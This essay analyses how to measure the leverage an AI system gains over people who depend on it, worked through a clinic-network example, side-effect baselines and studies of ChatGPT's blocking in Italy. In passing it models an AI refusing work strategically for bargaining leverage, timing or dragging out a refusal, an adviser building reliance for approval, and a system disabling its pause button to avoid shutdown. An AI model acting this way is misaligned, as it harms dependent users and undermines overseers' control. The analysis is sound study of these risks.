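The clinics' 300 points are already a sum over people. They stand for 3,000 fewer patients treated in a year, out of 12,000. The sum would be the same whether every town lost a quarter of its care or a few towns lost all of it. Adding points also counts one person's points as equal to another's. This is reasonable for patients treated, but utilities have no common unit, and one person with extreme preferences could dominate the total. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by starting from probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 for everyone.

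Another option is to look only at the worst-off person. This would draw attention to a town that lost all its care, but it would ignore losses to everyone else as long as they stayed better off than that person.

Heitzig and Potham's aggregate lies between the two:

Agg(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × Pow_i)

Here Pow_i is the power of person i, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much extra weight the least powerful people get. They derive this formula from conditions too. One is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the aggregate, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. Another is that adding an all-powerful person must leave it unchanged. For two patients and ξ = 1, the three methods compare like this:

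| Power of the two patients, in bits | Sum | Worst-off | Heitzig and Potham's aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2, while the AI cooperates | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 1, after a refusal that hurts both | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 0, after a refusal that hurts one | 2 | 0 | −0.32 |

The aggregate especially protects a person's last bit of power, the choice between two certain outcomes. Suppose several people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for this loss. The same is true of gains to three others with ξ = 2, and to seven others with ξ = 3. Gains to more people can make up for it. With ξ = 1, for example, it is enough for two other people to each go from two certain options to more than four.

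Heitzig and Potham designed the aggregate to guide an AI's choices, with an optional allowance for the AI breaking down, and it is awkward as a measure of loss. If a refusal takes the same number of bits from everyone, the aggregate falls by that number times ξ, however many people there are. With ξ = 1, it falls by 1 whether the refusal takes 1 bit each from ten patients or from ten million, although far more is at stake with ten million. The result can also depend almost entirely on ξ. If one of 1,000 patients with 2 bits each loses all choice, the aggregate falls by 0.004 with ξ = 1 and by about 10 with ξ = 10. A plain sum with the largest individual losses listed beside it is easier to interpret as a measure of leverage.

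### When help for one person harms another

Losses are hardest to add up when an AI helps some people at the expense of others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulations on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal square and then received a new goal. An AI assistant could move the boxes. The researchers trained it either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective gave any weight to the bystander.

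They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They then counted the layouts in which the bystander had less effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, with the trained assistant than with an assistant that acted at random:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximize the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
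| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a large difference to the two stronger assistants but no significant difference to the two weaker ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The assistant also harmed the bystander in other ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal square. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because moving the box would never have helped the user.

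The researchers also trained the assistant to maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

These percentages count layouts, so a slight reduction weighs as much as a severe one. The study also compares the assistant with one that moves boxes at random, which may open a path by accident, rather than with one that has stopped. Still, it shows how a single AI can affect two people in opposite ways. If the bystander would be better off without the assistant, the withdrawal loss is positive for the user and negative for the bystander. Added together, the two could cancel out even if the assistant had strong leverage over the user, who probably decides whether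 to keep it running. An analyst should therefore calculate the loss separately for the people who would make that decision.

### Whether to assume that goals are known

Oberman argues that a measure of human power should not depend on a probability distribution over goals, because a person has one utility function. He also rejects empowerment as a measure of loss, because it is counted in bits that are unconnected to any reward and so does not measure what people can still achieve by their own standards.

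Oberman offers a comparison that needs no distribution. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it gives at least as much attainable utility for every possible utility function. By this test, the patient has at least as much power with the booking system as without it, because whatever she wants, she could always reproduce the staff's errors by picking times at random. But the comparison doesn't measure the size of her loss, and it can't rank many pairs of situations. His example is a person who is wealthy but housebound and another who is poor but mobile. To get a number, he too has to choose a utility function, and he uses the one the person had at the start.

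The reason to leave goals open is that nobody can identify them with confidence. Heitzig and Potham cite research showing that people's goals change, that their behavior is often consistent with several goals, and that predictions of what they want are always uncertain. Heitzig and Potham are partly concerned about AI systems that act on a mistaken belief about what people want. An analyst who makes the same mistake gets a wrong measurement, which does less harm and is easier to correct.

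For measuring leverage, Oberman has the better argument. An AI can't extract anything from the patient by threatening to take away appointment times she would never use. Counting options can even show a loss when people have made a choice they are happy with. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on vacation. The argument for counting many goals gets stronger over longer periods, because a refusal that closes off something nobody wants today may matter a great deal in ten years.

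As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting the sum over goals by current beliefs about what the person wants. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the patient wants nine o'clock and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining fifteen times. If the refusal removes eight of the sixteen times, including nine o'clock, her power falls by 4.2 bits. If it removes eight times but leaves nine o'clock, her power falls by 0.08 bits. The unweighted measure gave 1 bit in both cases. Oberman's objection applies to these weights too, but they can at least be based on evidence about this patient.

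The analyst can start with the clinics' stated goal, then repeat the calculation for other goals the managers might plausibly adopt. If the refusal causes a loss of 300 points on one goal and none on another, those two figures are more useful to the managers than an average of 150.

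## Fixing what refusal means and what to compare it with

The loss of 300 points depends on the kind of refusal as well as the goal. In the example, the clinics' AI system stops all its work on the first day, never resumes, and leaves the rival free to take over. The refusal policy R has to specify all of this, because under other kinds of refusal the clinics could lose anything from almost nothing to 720 points.

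### Who refuses, what and for how long

If a single copy of the system refuses, the managers can start another copy and lose almost nothing. If every copy of the model refuses, they have to switch to the rival and lose 300 points. Having a choice of suppliers gives little protection if all of them build on one model. If the rival turns out to run on the same model, or on another model from the same developer that also refuses, the managers have only manual work to fall back on and lose 720 points.

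Mohseni considers the widest case. The AI side of the model is every AI system in use at a given time, including copies and variants, and most of the results treat it as one party. This suits a question about humanity's dependence on AI as a whole, but would exaggerate the leverage of a single product. Systems grouped this way may not all refuse together. Copies of a model share trained parameters, so a situation that leads one to refuse will probably lead the others to do the same, while models from different developers have less in common. An analyst who is unsure can report all three figures.

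A refusal may also cover only some tasks. Suppose there is no rival, and the clinics manage 80 points a month if the system stops only taking bookings, 50 if it stops only reading scans, and 40 if it stops both. The monthly losses are 20, 50 and 60. The first two add up to more than the third because unread scans already hold up treatment, so losing the booking service as well does less extra harm. The system could therefore get five sixths of its leverage by refusing to read scans while still taking bookings.

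The length of the refusal matters too. With the rival available again, the managers can either work by hand until the refusal ends or order the rival at once. If they know from the start how long the refusal will last, and return to the original system afterwards, their losses are:

| Length of refusal | Loss if they work by hand | Loss if they order the rival | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 90 | 60 |
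| 3 months | 180 | 210 | 180 |
| 4 months | 240 | 220 | 220 |
| 6 months | 360 | 240 | 240 |
| 12 months | 720 | 300 | 300 |

People would lose three fifths as much from a three-month refusal as from a year-long one, because the rival would arrive too late to help. After four months, each additional month adds only 10 points to the loss.

The managers may not know how long the refusal will last. If three months and twelve months are equally likely, their best plan is to order the rival at once, and they lose an average of 255 points. If they knew the length in advance, they would lose an average of 240. Warning them before the refusal starts makes a bigger difference. If the system announces on the first day that it will stop in three months, the managers can install the rival while the system is still working. They get 3 × 100 + 9 × 90 − 30 = 1,080 points and lose 120. If it stops after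 three months without warning, they get 3 × 100 + 3 × 40 + 6 × 90 − 30 = 930 and lose 270. R should therefore include what the AI tells people about its plans.

### Whether refusing means doing nothing

The simplest refusal policy is to do nothing, but the effect of doing nothing depends on the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, contrast a cleaning robot, which can usually stop safely, with an AI driving a car on a highway, which will probably crash if it does nothing. For the car, an analyst could define R as pulling over and declining to drive further. A crash would then count as damage, the second part of people's total exposure, and the withdrawal loss would cover only the unfinished journey.

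An idle AI also differs from an absent one. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. If the clinics' system stays connected but ignores every request, patients may keep sending it bookings and waiting for replies. If the managers disconnect it, patients will telephone. The formula's second maximum already allows for the managers disconnecting an idle system, as long as the model includes disconnection among their actions.

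### What counts as cooperation

For leverage that comes from refusing to continue, the cooperation policy C should be the service the AI provides now rather than the best service it could provide. Suppose the clinics' system could treat 120 points' worth of patients a month if it worked differently. Over a year that would be 1,440 points, and the difference from the best alternative would be 540 instead of 300. The system could offer the clinics the extra 240 points, but they wouldn't lose those points if it refused to continue, because they don't get them now.

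An exception is when an AI has already begun to hold back. If the system delivered 120 points a month last year and has since cut its service to 100, comparing refusal with the present service would make its leverage appear to fall from 540 to 300, even though the cut is already a partial refusal. The earlier level of service is then the better choice for C, provided the system could still deliver it.

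In either case, the first term measures what people and the AI achieve together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about single decisions. It defines the marginal value of an AI's information as the value of the decision with both the AI's and the human's information, minus its value with the human's alone. An AI that is useful to a novice may add almost nothing for an expert who already knows what it would say. The marginal value can also exceed the value of the AI's information alone, if the AI's information and the human's complement each other. An AI's high score on a test of reading scans therefore doesn't show how much a radiologist would lose without the AI.

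### Baselines in research on side effects

With R and C settled, the formula compares two futures that start today. An analyst could instead compare the present with the past, or with a world in which the AI never arrived. Researchers trying to prevent side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase on its way across a room, have studied these choices closely. They reduce an AI agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects what the agent learns to do.

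The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show its weakness in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room to reach a goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can undo it, so an agent penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

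The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But a new problem appears in a second simulation, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a change from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

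Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At each step, it compares what the agent does with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But comparing only the next moment misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Researchers therefore simulate both branches further into the future, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare the results.

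*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) argues that this baseline prevents offsetting even when it is desirable. For example, an agent driving a car speeds up on a road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means running the light. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted accident when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake. Similarly, the penalty gives an agent that opens the front door to go shopping no reason to close the door afterwards.

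Vika suggests going back to a baseline of inaction from the start and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that this kind of reward, if large enough to prevent offsetting, may also lead the agent to ignore other damage. They add that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has an incentive to avoid being shut down. They conclude that the field still needs a new baseline.

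### What changes when the question is leverage

Interference and offsetting are problems because the agent learns from the penalty. An analyst who only measures an AI's leverage doesn't reward it for anything, so the measurement creates no incentive to do either. Those incentives would return if a developer trained a system to keep the withdrawal loss low, since the system could do that by providing a worse service.

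For leverage, the baseline should be a situation that people could face, so the right comparison is refusal from the present state onward. The clinics' managers could find tomorrow that the system refuses to work, but they can't go back to the day they installed it or to a world where they never did.

The stepwise baseline also starts from the present state, so it includes the effects of the AI's earlier actions. In Vika's examples this is a fault, because the agent has no reason to close a door it opened. It is an advantage for measuring leverage, because if staff have lost practice while the system did their work, they will have to cope with a refusal using the skills they have now.

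But looking only one step ahead doesn't work for leverage. The clinics would lose 60 points in a one-month refusal. Twelve such losses add up to 720, but the clinics would lose only 300 in a year-long refusal. The sum is too high because no single month's refusal would justify ordering the rival.

*Who's in Charge?* uses an informal version of the same comparison. Its instructions for rating a user's reliance on an assistant include the key question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" A user who can function normally without the assistant is rated as having no dependency, however much they use it.

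### No-interaction baseline and disagreement point

Before the clinics had the AI system, their staff managed 70 points a month by hand, or 840 a year. Now they manage 40 a month, or 480 a year, because some have left and the rest are out of practice. If there is no rival, refusal costs 1,200 − 480 = 720 points. The figure of 840 divides this loss into two parts:

1,200 − 480 = (1,200 − 840) + (840 − 480)

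720 = 360 + 360

The first part, half of the system's leverage, is its benefit compared with never having had it. The other half is the loss caused by the decline in the clinics' manual skills since they adopted it. If manual work fell further, to 20 points a month, the benefit would still be 360, but the clinics would lose 960 if the system refused.

In Mohseni's terms, 840 is the no-interaction baseline and 480 is the disagreement point. A relationship is mutualistic in the biological sense if each side does better than its no-interaction baseline, but bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point. Suppose the system would keep working only if the managers accepted changes that reduced their yearly points by 500, to 700. That is better than 480 but worse than 840, so they would have reason to accept and also reason to wish they had never installed the system.

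In Mohseni's model, the cost of conflict is the gap between the two levels as a fraction of the baseline. At the clinics the fraction would be 360 / 840, or about 43%, and lost skill would account for all of it.

A rival can raise the disagreement point above the no-interaction baseline. With the rival available, the managers get 900 points after a refusal, more than the 840 they had before any AI. Mohseni's fraction would have to be negative to represent this.

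The rival also makes it less clear what the no-interaction baseline should be. If the clinics had no AI, they would get 840 points. If they had never installed this system, they could still order the rival now, and their staff would do better while they waited for it, so they would get 3 × 70 + 9 × 90 − 30 = 990 points. With 990 as the baseline, the loss of 300 divides into a benefit of 210 and a lost-skill part of 90. Lost skill matters much less than before because the clinics would rely on their staff's unaided skill for only three months.

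The starting state and the world without the AI can also differ. Suppose there is no rival, and retirements would have reduced manual work to 60 points a month even if the system had never arrived. The staff's output when the system arrived is still 840 points a year, but without the system it would now be 720. The AI would be responsible for only 240 of the 360 points of lost skill. People would still lose 720 points if the AI refused, because the cause of the staff's decline doesn't affect how much work they can do now.

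| Comparison world, with no rival | Points over 12 months | Difference from 1,200 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 840 | 360 | How much more do the clinics achieve than when the system arrived? |
| AI never deployed, with the retirements | 720 | 480 | How much better off are they for having installed it? |
| Refusal from now on | 480 | 720 | How much leverage does it have today? |
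| Refusal for one month | 1,140 | 60 | How much does this month's work add? |

Managers deciding whether to install a system need forecasts of both the second and third figures, because a system can be well worth having and still leave them with a very poor fallback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends asking whether people can reverse their delegation to AI in practice, and lists fallback systems, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures as ways to make interruption less harmful. If regular practice kept the clinics' staff at 70 points a month without harming the service, refusal would mean a loss of 360 points instead of 720.

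None of these baselines determines what people are owed. Mohseni uses the pre-AI baseline to test the hope that AI will leave people better off, and acknowledges that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently. We need a moral baseline to decide whether a refusal wrongs anyone, but not to calculate how much people would lose from it.

### Oberman's index

Oberman tracks the fraction of a person's behavior that follows an AI adviser, written ε (epsilon), from one round to the next:

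ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here ε′ is the fraction in the next round, η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. If reliance doesn't fade and every message has η = 0.1, ε rises from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19, growing more slowly as less independent behavior remains.

The index uses four values, which the clinics can illustrate if we treat their system as an adviser and leave out the rival:

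- The value attainable alone at deployment is the most that people could have achieved then without the adviser. For the clinics it is 840.
- The value attainable alone now is the most they could achieve without it from their present state, which is 480.
- The guaranteed value is the most they can be sure of now, whatever the adviser says. They choose a plan that doesn't depend on the messages, but a fraction ε of their behavior follows the advice anyway, and the calculation assumes the worst possible messages. Suppose this is 240.
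- The actual value is what they can achieve with the advice they really get, which is 1,200.

Oberman's index is the first value minus the last, so the clinics score 840 − 1,200 = −360. A negative score means that they are better off than they would have been alone at deployment. The other two values divide the index into three terms:

840 − 1,200 = (840 − 480) + (480 − 240) − (1,200 − 240)

−360 = 360 + 240 − 960

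The first term, displacement, is the loss from past changes to people's situation. The second, the channel term, is the further loss they would risk because some of their behavior follows advice that could be harmful. The third is a credit for an adviser that does better than the worst case. Oberman proves that as ε rises, the guaranteed value falls or stays the same for every goal a person might have, provided that the adviser's messages can recommend anything the person might do anyway.

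The withdrawal loss equals the credit minus the channel term, 960 − 240 = 720. This relation is not in Oberman's paper, but it follows from the definitions if people carry out their own best plan once the adviser goes silent. The index therefore equals the displacement term minus the withdrawal loss, 360 − 720 = −360. If the system became more helpful and nothing else changed, the index would fall, indicating less disempowerment, while the system's leverage would rise.

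Oberman also gives an example of why an adviser might build reliance. In each round, a person chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, the person would always choose the hard task, but the adviser recommends the easy one, so the guaranteed value is 1 − ε per round. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, which increases with the person's reliance on the adviser. A message that builds reliance reduces approval by 0.1 in that round. When ε is 0, the message raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round.

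Each later round counts 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round brings the adviser a total of 0.097 over the remaining 14, which is less than the 0.1 it loses by sending the message. In a session of 16 rounds the message brings 0.102, so the adviser's best policy is to send it. The person's reliance would rise only to 1%, because a second message would lose the adviser more than it brought. If the relationship had no fixed end, the same formulas imply that the adviser would go on building reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behavior followed its advice.

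Resetting the relationship every 15 rounds would remove this incentive, and enforcing a limit on ε would bound the channel term. Neither would reverse displacement or restore the skills people lose through disuse. The model does not include this loss of skill.

The clinic calculation above went beyond the model by using the staff's present skill. If the analyst kept the staff's skill fixed, the value they could attain alone now would be 840 instead of 480. The index would still be −360, but the calculated withdrawal loss would be 360, half the true figure. Oberman's accounting can measure leverage only if the description of people's present state includes what they can still do unaided.

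### A robot that might stop working

An objective based on Heitzig and Potham's aggregate of human power could give an AI system a reason to prevent people from pausing it. In one of their examples, a person has 100 bits of power while the system is active and 90 while it is paused, not counting the power to pause or destroy it. The 10-bit difference is a withdrawal loss. The system leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it with a probability below about 1 in 11. If the person relied on the system more, it would disable the button at an even lower probability of a press.

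To discourage dependence, they suggest that designers add a chance of breakdown to the robot's world model, so that at each step the robot might stop working, either temporarily or permanently. This chance should be higher than the rate at which the robot discounts the future. The power people would have without the robot then affects its choices even while it is working.

A simple calculation for the clinics, in points instead of bits and with no rival, shows how this could help. Suppose the system can either do as much of the work as possible, which gives 100 points a month but leaves the staff at 40 without it, or leave them enough work to keep in practice, which gives 95 points a month and keeps them at 70. If the system is expected to be out of action for a fraction p of the time, the first plan averages 100 − 60p points a month and the second averages 95 − 25p. The second is better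 if p is more than one seventh. Over a year, a 2.4% monthly chance of permanent breakdown is about enough to reach this level. With a smaller chance, the system would do better by letting the staff's skills decline.

Heitzig and Potham suggest this but report no test of it. It also doesn't measure leverage, because the objective combines futures in which the robot works with those in which it has stopped. An analyst could measure leverage with the same world model by calculating people's power with the robot working throughout and with it defunct from the start, then taking the difference.

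Even then, one robot breaking down is a narrow kind of refusal. It doesn't include other systems that stop at the same time, unless the designers add them to the model. It also doesn't include damage the robot might do. To cover that, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a separate possibility that the robot becomes corrupted. Once it is corrupted, the objective counts people's power as negative, so while the robot is still sound, it has a reason to limit the harm it could do if corrupted.

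A breakdown also happens at random, while an AI that refuses on purpose could choose when to stop. The clinics would lose 300 points if their system stopped while the rival was on sale, but 720 if it waited until the rival's maker had gone out of business. Treating refusal as a small, constant chance of breakdown counts the larger loss only in proportion to how often the rival is likely to be unavailable.

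## Estimating people's best alternative

The managers can take the first term of the formula from their records because it describes work the AI system already does. The second term describes a year that has not happened, so a real clinic network would have to estimate the numbers that the example has so far supplied: 40 points a month by hand, 90 with the rival, and three months and 30 points to install the rival.

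### Substitutes, queues and lost skills

The estimate starts with a list of everyone and everything that could do the system's work, leaving out any substitute that would refuse at the same time, however good it is. Often the managers can't be sure whether a substitute would refuse. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the rival would refuse too, and that they would find out only after installing it. They would then lose 750 points, 720 from working by hand all year and 30 wasted on the rival. If the rival cooperated, they would lose 300. Their average loss from ordering it would be 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 750 = 390 points, still much less than the 720 they would lose by giving up on it.

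*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare that disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. Two AI suppliers that rely on the same company could go down together even if their models are unrelated. Shared infrastructure matters less when an AI refuses to cooperate than when something breaks down, unless the AI that refuses also runs the infrastructure.

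Each month the clinics wait for the rival costs them 50 points. If installation takes d months, a year-long refusal costs 150 + 50d points, which gives the familiar 300 when d is 3. (If d is more than 11.4, they do better to work by hand all year.)

Suppliers usually quote installation times for one customer in normal conditions. If the AI system refused everywhere, all its customers would want the rival at once. Suppose there are four networks like this one, and the rival's maker has a single team that needs three months at each. The first three networks would get the rival after three, six and nine months and would lose 300, 450 and 600 points. The fourth would have to wait a year, so it would work by hand and lose 720. The total loss would be 2,070 points, but measuring each network separately and adding up the results would give 1,200. Similarly, one network can hire temporary radiologists,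 but there may not be enough for all four.

Chatbot users have plenty of substitutes as long as only one service stops. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users for *What is Generative AI Worth?* and found that they use an average of 2.6 AI products. But 81% use ChatGPT, while 55% use Gemini and 19% use Claude. If ChatGPT stopped, many people could turn to a service they already know, but that service would need enough computing power to serve many more people.

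The staff's skills may also recover during a refusal. Suppose practice and new hires raise manual work by 5 points a month until it reaches 70, its level before the AI system arrived. Without a rival, the clinics would then get 735 points over the year instead of 480, and their loss would fall from 720 to 465. With the rival, their loss would fall only from 300 to 285, because they would rely on manual work for just three months. The analyst therefore needs a good estimate of skill recovery mainly when there is no other substitute.

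### How the loss grows with time

If a refusal lasts m months, the clinics lose 60m points by working by hand. They lose 180 + 10m points by ordering the rival, provided the refusal lasts at least the three months the rival takes to install. The two losses are equal at 3.6 months, so switching is the better choice only if the managers know the refusal will last longer than that.

Now suppose the rival's maker offers to keep its system installed and ready for 5 points a month, or 60 a year. If the AI system refused, the clinics could switch on the first day and lose only 10 points a month:

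| Length of refusal | Loss without standby | Loss with standby | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 months | 180 | 30 | 150 |
| 6 months | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| 12 months | 300 | 120 | 180 |

The fee doesn't appear in the loss because the managers pay it whether or not the system refuses. It lowers the first term of the formula to 1,140 and the second to 1,020, leaving a difference of 120. As insurance, the standby is worth 60 points a year only if the managers see more than a one-in-three chance of a long refusal starting at the beginning of the year. The standby may be worth more in practice because it also weakens the system's bargaining position.

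When managers don't know how long a refusal will last, it may be better to wait before ordering the rival. Suppose the refusal will last either one month or a year. If they order the rival at once, they lose 90 points if it lasts a month and 300 if it lasts a year. If they work by hand for a month and order the rival only if the system is still refusing, they lose 60 or 350. Waiting loses less on average unless the chance of a year-long refusal is more than three in eight. An AI system that kept promising to resume next month could hold the clinics to manual work all year if managers kept believing it.

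People may also settle for a passable plan. They may not know that a rival exists, or they may keep working by hand because nobody has the authority to spend the 30 points.

When an AI system is actually withdrawn, people may not choose their best alternative. The observed loss is therefore an upper limit on the withdrawal loss for an interruption of that length, provided everyone affected really lost access.

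### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored access four weeks later. Two groups of economists used the block to study software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Both compared the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries over the same period, to cancel out anything that affected all the countries equally. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a clear loss of output. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no overall loss, and a gain among less experienced developers.

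| | Bonabi and colleagues | Kreitmeir and Raschky |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain |
| Period | Eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after | Four working days before the block and four after it began |
| Main measure | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes each week | Whether a developer produced anything on a given day |
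| All developers | Down 6.4% | No significant change |
| Less experienced developers | Down 15.2% (newest quarter of accounts) | About 10% more likely to be active for two days, then a smaller effect (accounts opened since 2017) |

Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days were too few to show the effect, but they also estimate that output fell by 7.9% in the first week, which includes the same four days. The results may differ because the studies measure productivity differently. A developer who made fewer changes but spread them over more days would count as less productive in one study and more productive in the other. The groups also differ, because an account opened in 2017 could belong to someone with six years on the site.

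Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that less experienced developers gained because they stopped losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite an analysis of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. But developers as a whole became about a third less likely to close a reported problem in their software on a given day. The results also depend heavily on the measure used. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of their paper, looked at releases of finished software and reported that output fell by about half for two working days before recovering.

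The studies also disagree about which substitutes were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give later dates for their arrival in Europe, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, so it is unlikely that many Italians switched to them. GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool, kept working. To find out whether developers used it instead, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. Some developers may have switched to Copilot, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

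Others kept using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in searches for virtual private networks, which can make an Italian user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues argue that this made little difference, because they get similar results from the first week alone, before many people would have found a way around the block. But the rise began within days, so that test doesn't rule out an effect on their results.

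Both studies average over everyone, including anyone who evaded the block and developers who had never used ChatGPT, so they understate the loss to users who were cut off. If a third of the Italian developers had been using ChatGPT, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 19% among users. ChatGPT had been out for only four months, so few developers could have forgotten how to work without it.

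After the block ended, output in Italy returned to its earlier level but didn't rise above it, which suggests that work was lost rather than delayed, since developers catching up on delayed work should have raised output further. Output from the newest accounts was still 8.5% below its earlier level during the following four weeks, although the evidence for this is weaker. Bonabi and colleagues also found, again on weaker evidence, that developers took up 8.4% fewer programming languages that were new to them during the block. In a long refusal, people might therefore regain old skills through practice but learn new ones more slowly.

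The block affected financial analysts too. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts, a useful comparison group because they covered the same companies but kept their access. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block, with a larger drop among those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. Forecasts also became less accurate.

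In an earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the same researchers found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to AI did about 9% worse during the block than shares in less exposed ones. This figure can't be used as an estimate of the monthly loss, because a share price depends on expected profits for years ahead, and investors didn't know the block would last only four weeks.

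### Outages and a four-day break

Shorter interruptions are more common. Singapore Management University describes a study that found stock trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume during ChatGPT outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, examines small investors' trades in five-minute intervals and reports that trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages and the number of trades by 6.3%.

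Drops in trading during ChatGPT outages are good evidence that investors use ChatGPT, because investors don't choose when outages start, but they are poor evidence of how much anyone lost. An investor can make the same trade an hour later, and one who never makes it may be better off. To estimate the withdrawal loss from lost trades, the analyst would need to know what the trades were worth to the people who would have made them.

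Oh and colleagues recorded in much more detail what people do instead. They asked ten frequent users in South Korea, a mix of students and workers, to go four working days without language models and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. The participants went back to search engines, which they found slow, and asked other people for help, which many had come to see as a burden on those people. Two found human help better than a language model's. Some sent emails in imperfect English or abandoned tasks, and one postponed work until the study was over.

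Most of these plans are passable but not the best available. They suit a four-day break, since hardly anyone would retrain or reorganize their work for so short a time. The participants also chose to take part. One said she wouldn't have joined with a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. People can skip a study like this when they most need AI, so it will tend to understate what they would lose from a refusal they couldn't avoid.

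The participants often underestimated how long their work would take without AI. The clinics' managers could make the same mistake if they based the 40-point figure on what staff believe they could do by hand.

### Doctors after AI

An interruption in AI access shows how well people cope with the skills they have now. To tell whether those skills have declined, researchers also need to know how well the same people worked before they had AI.

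Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had records of this kind from four centers in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

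This measures lost skill, which is only part of what people would lose if the AI were withdrawn. They would also lose the benefit of using it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the Polish doctors gained as much over their original 28.4%, they would reach 36.5% with the system and lose 14.1 points without it. Six of those points would come from the decline in their unaided work. This calculation is only illustrative because the trials involved other doctors.

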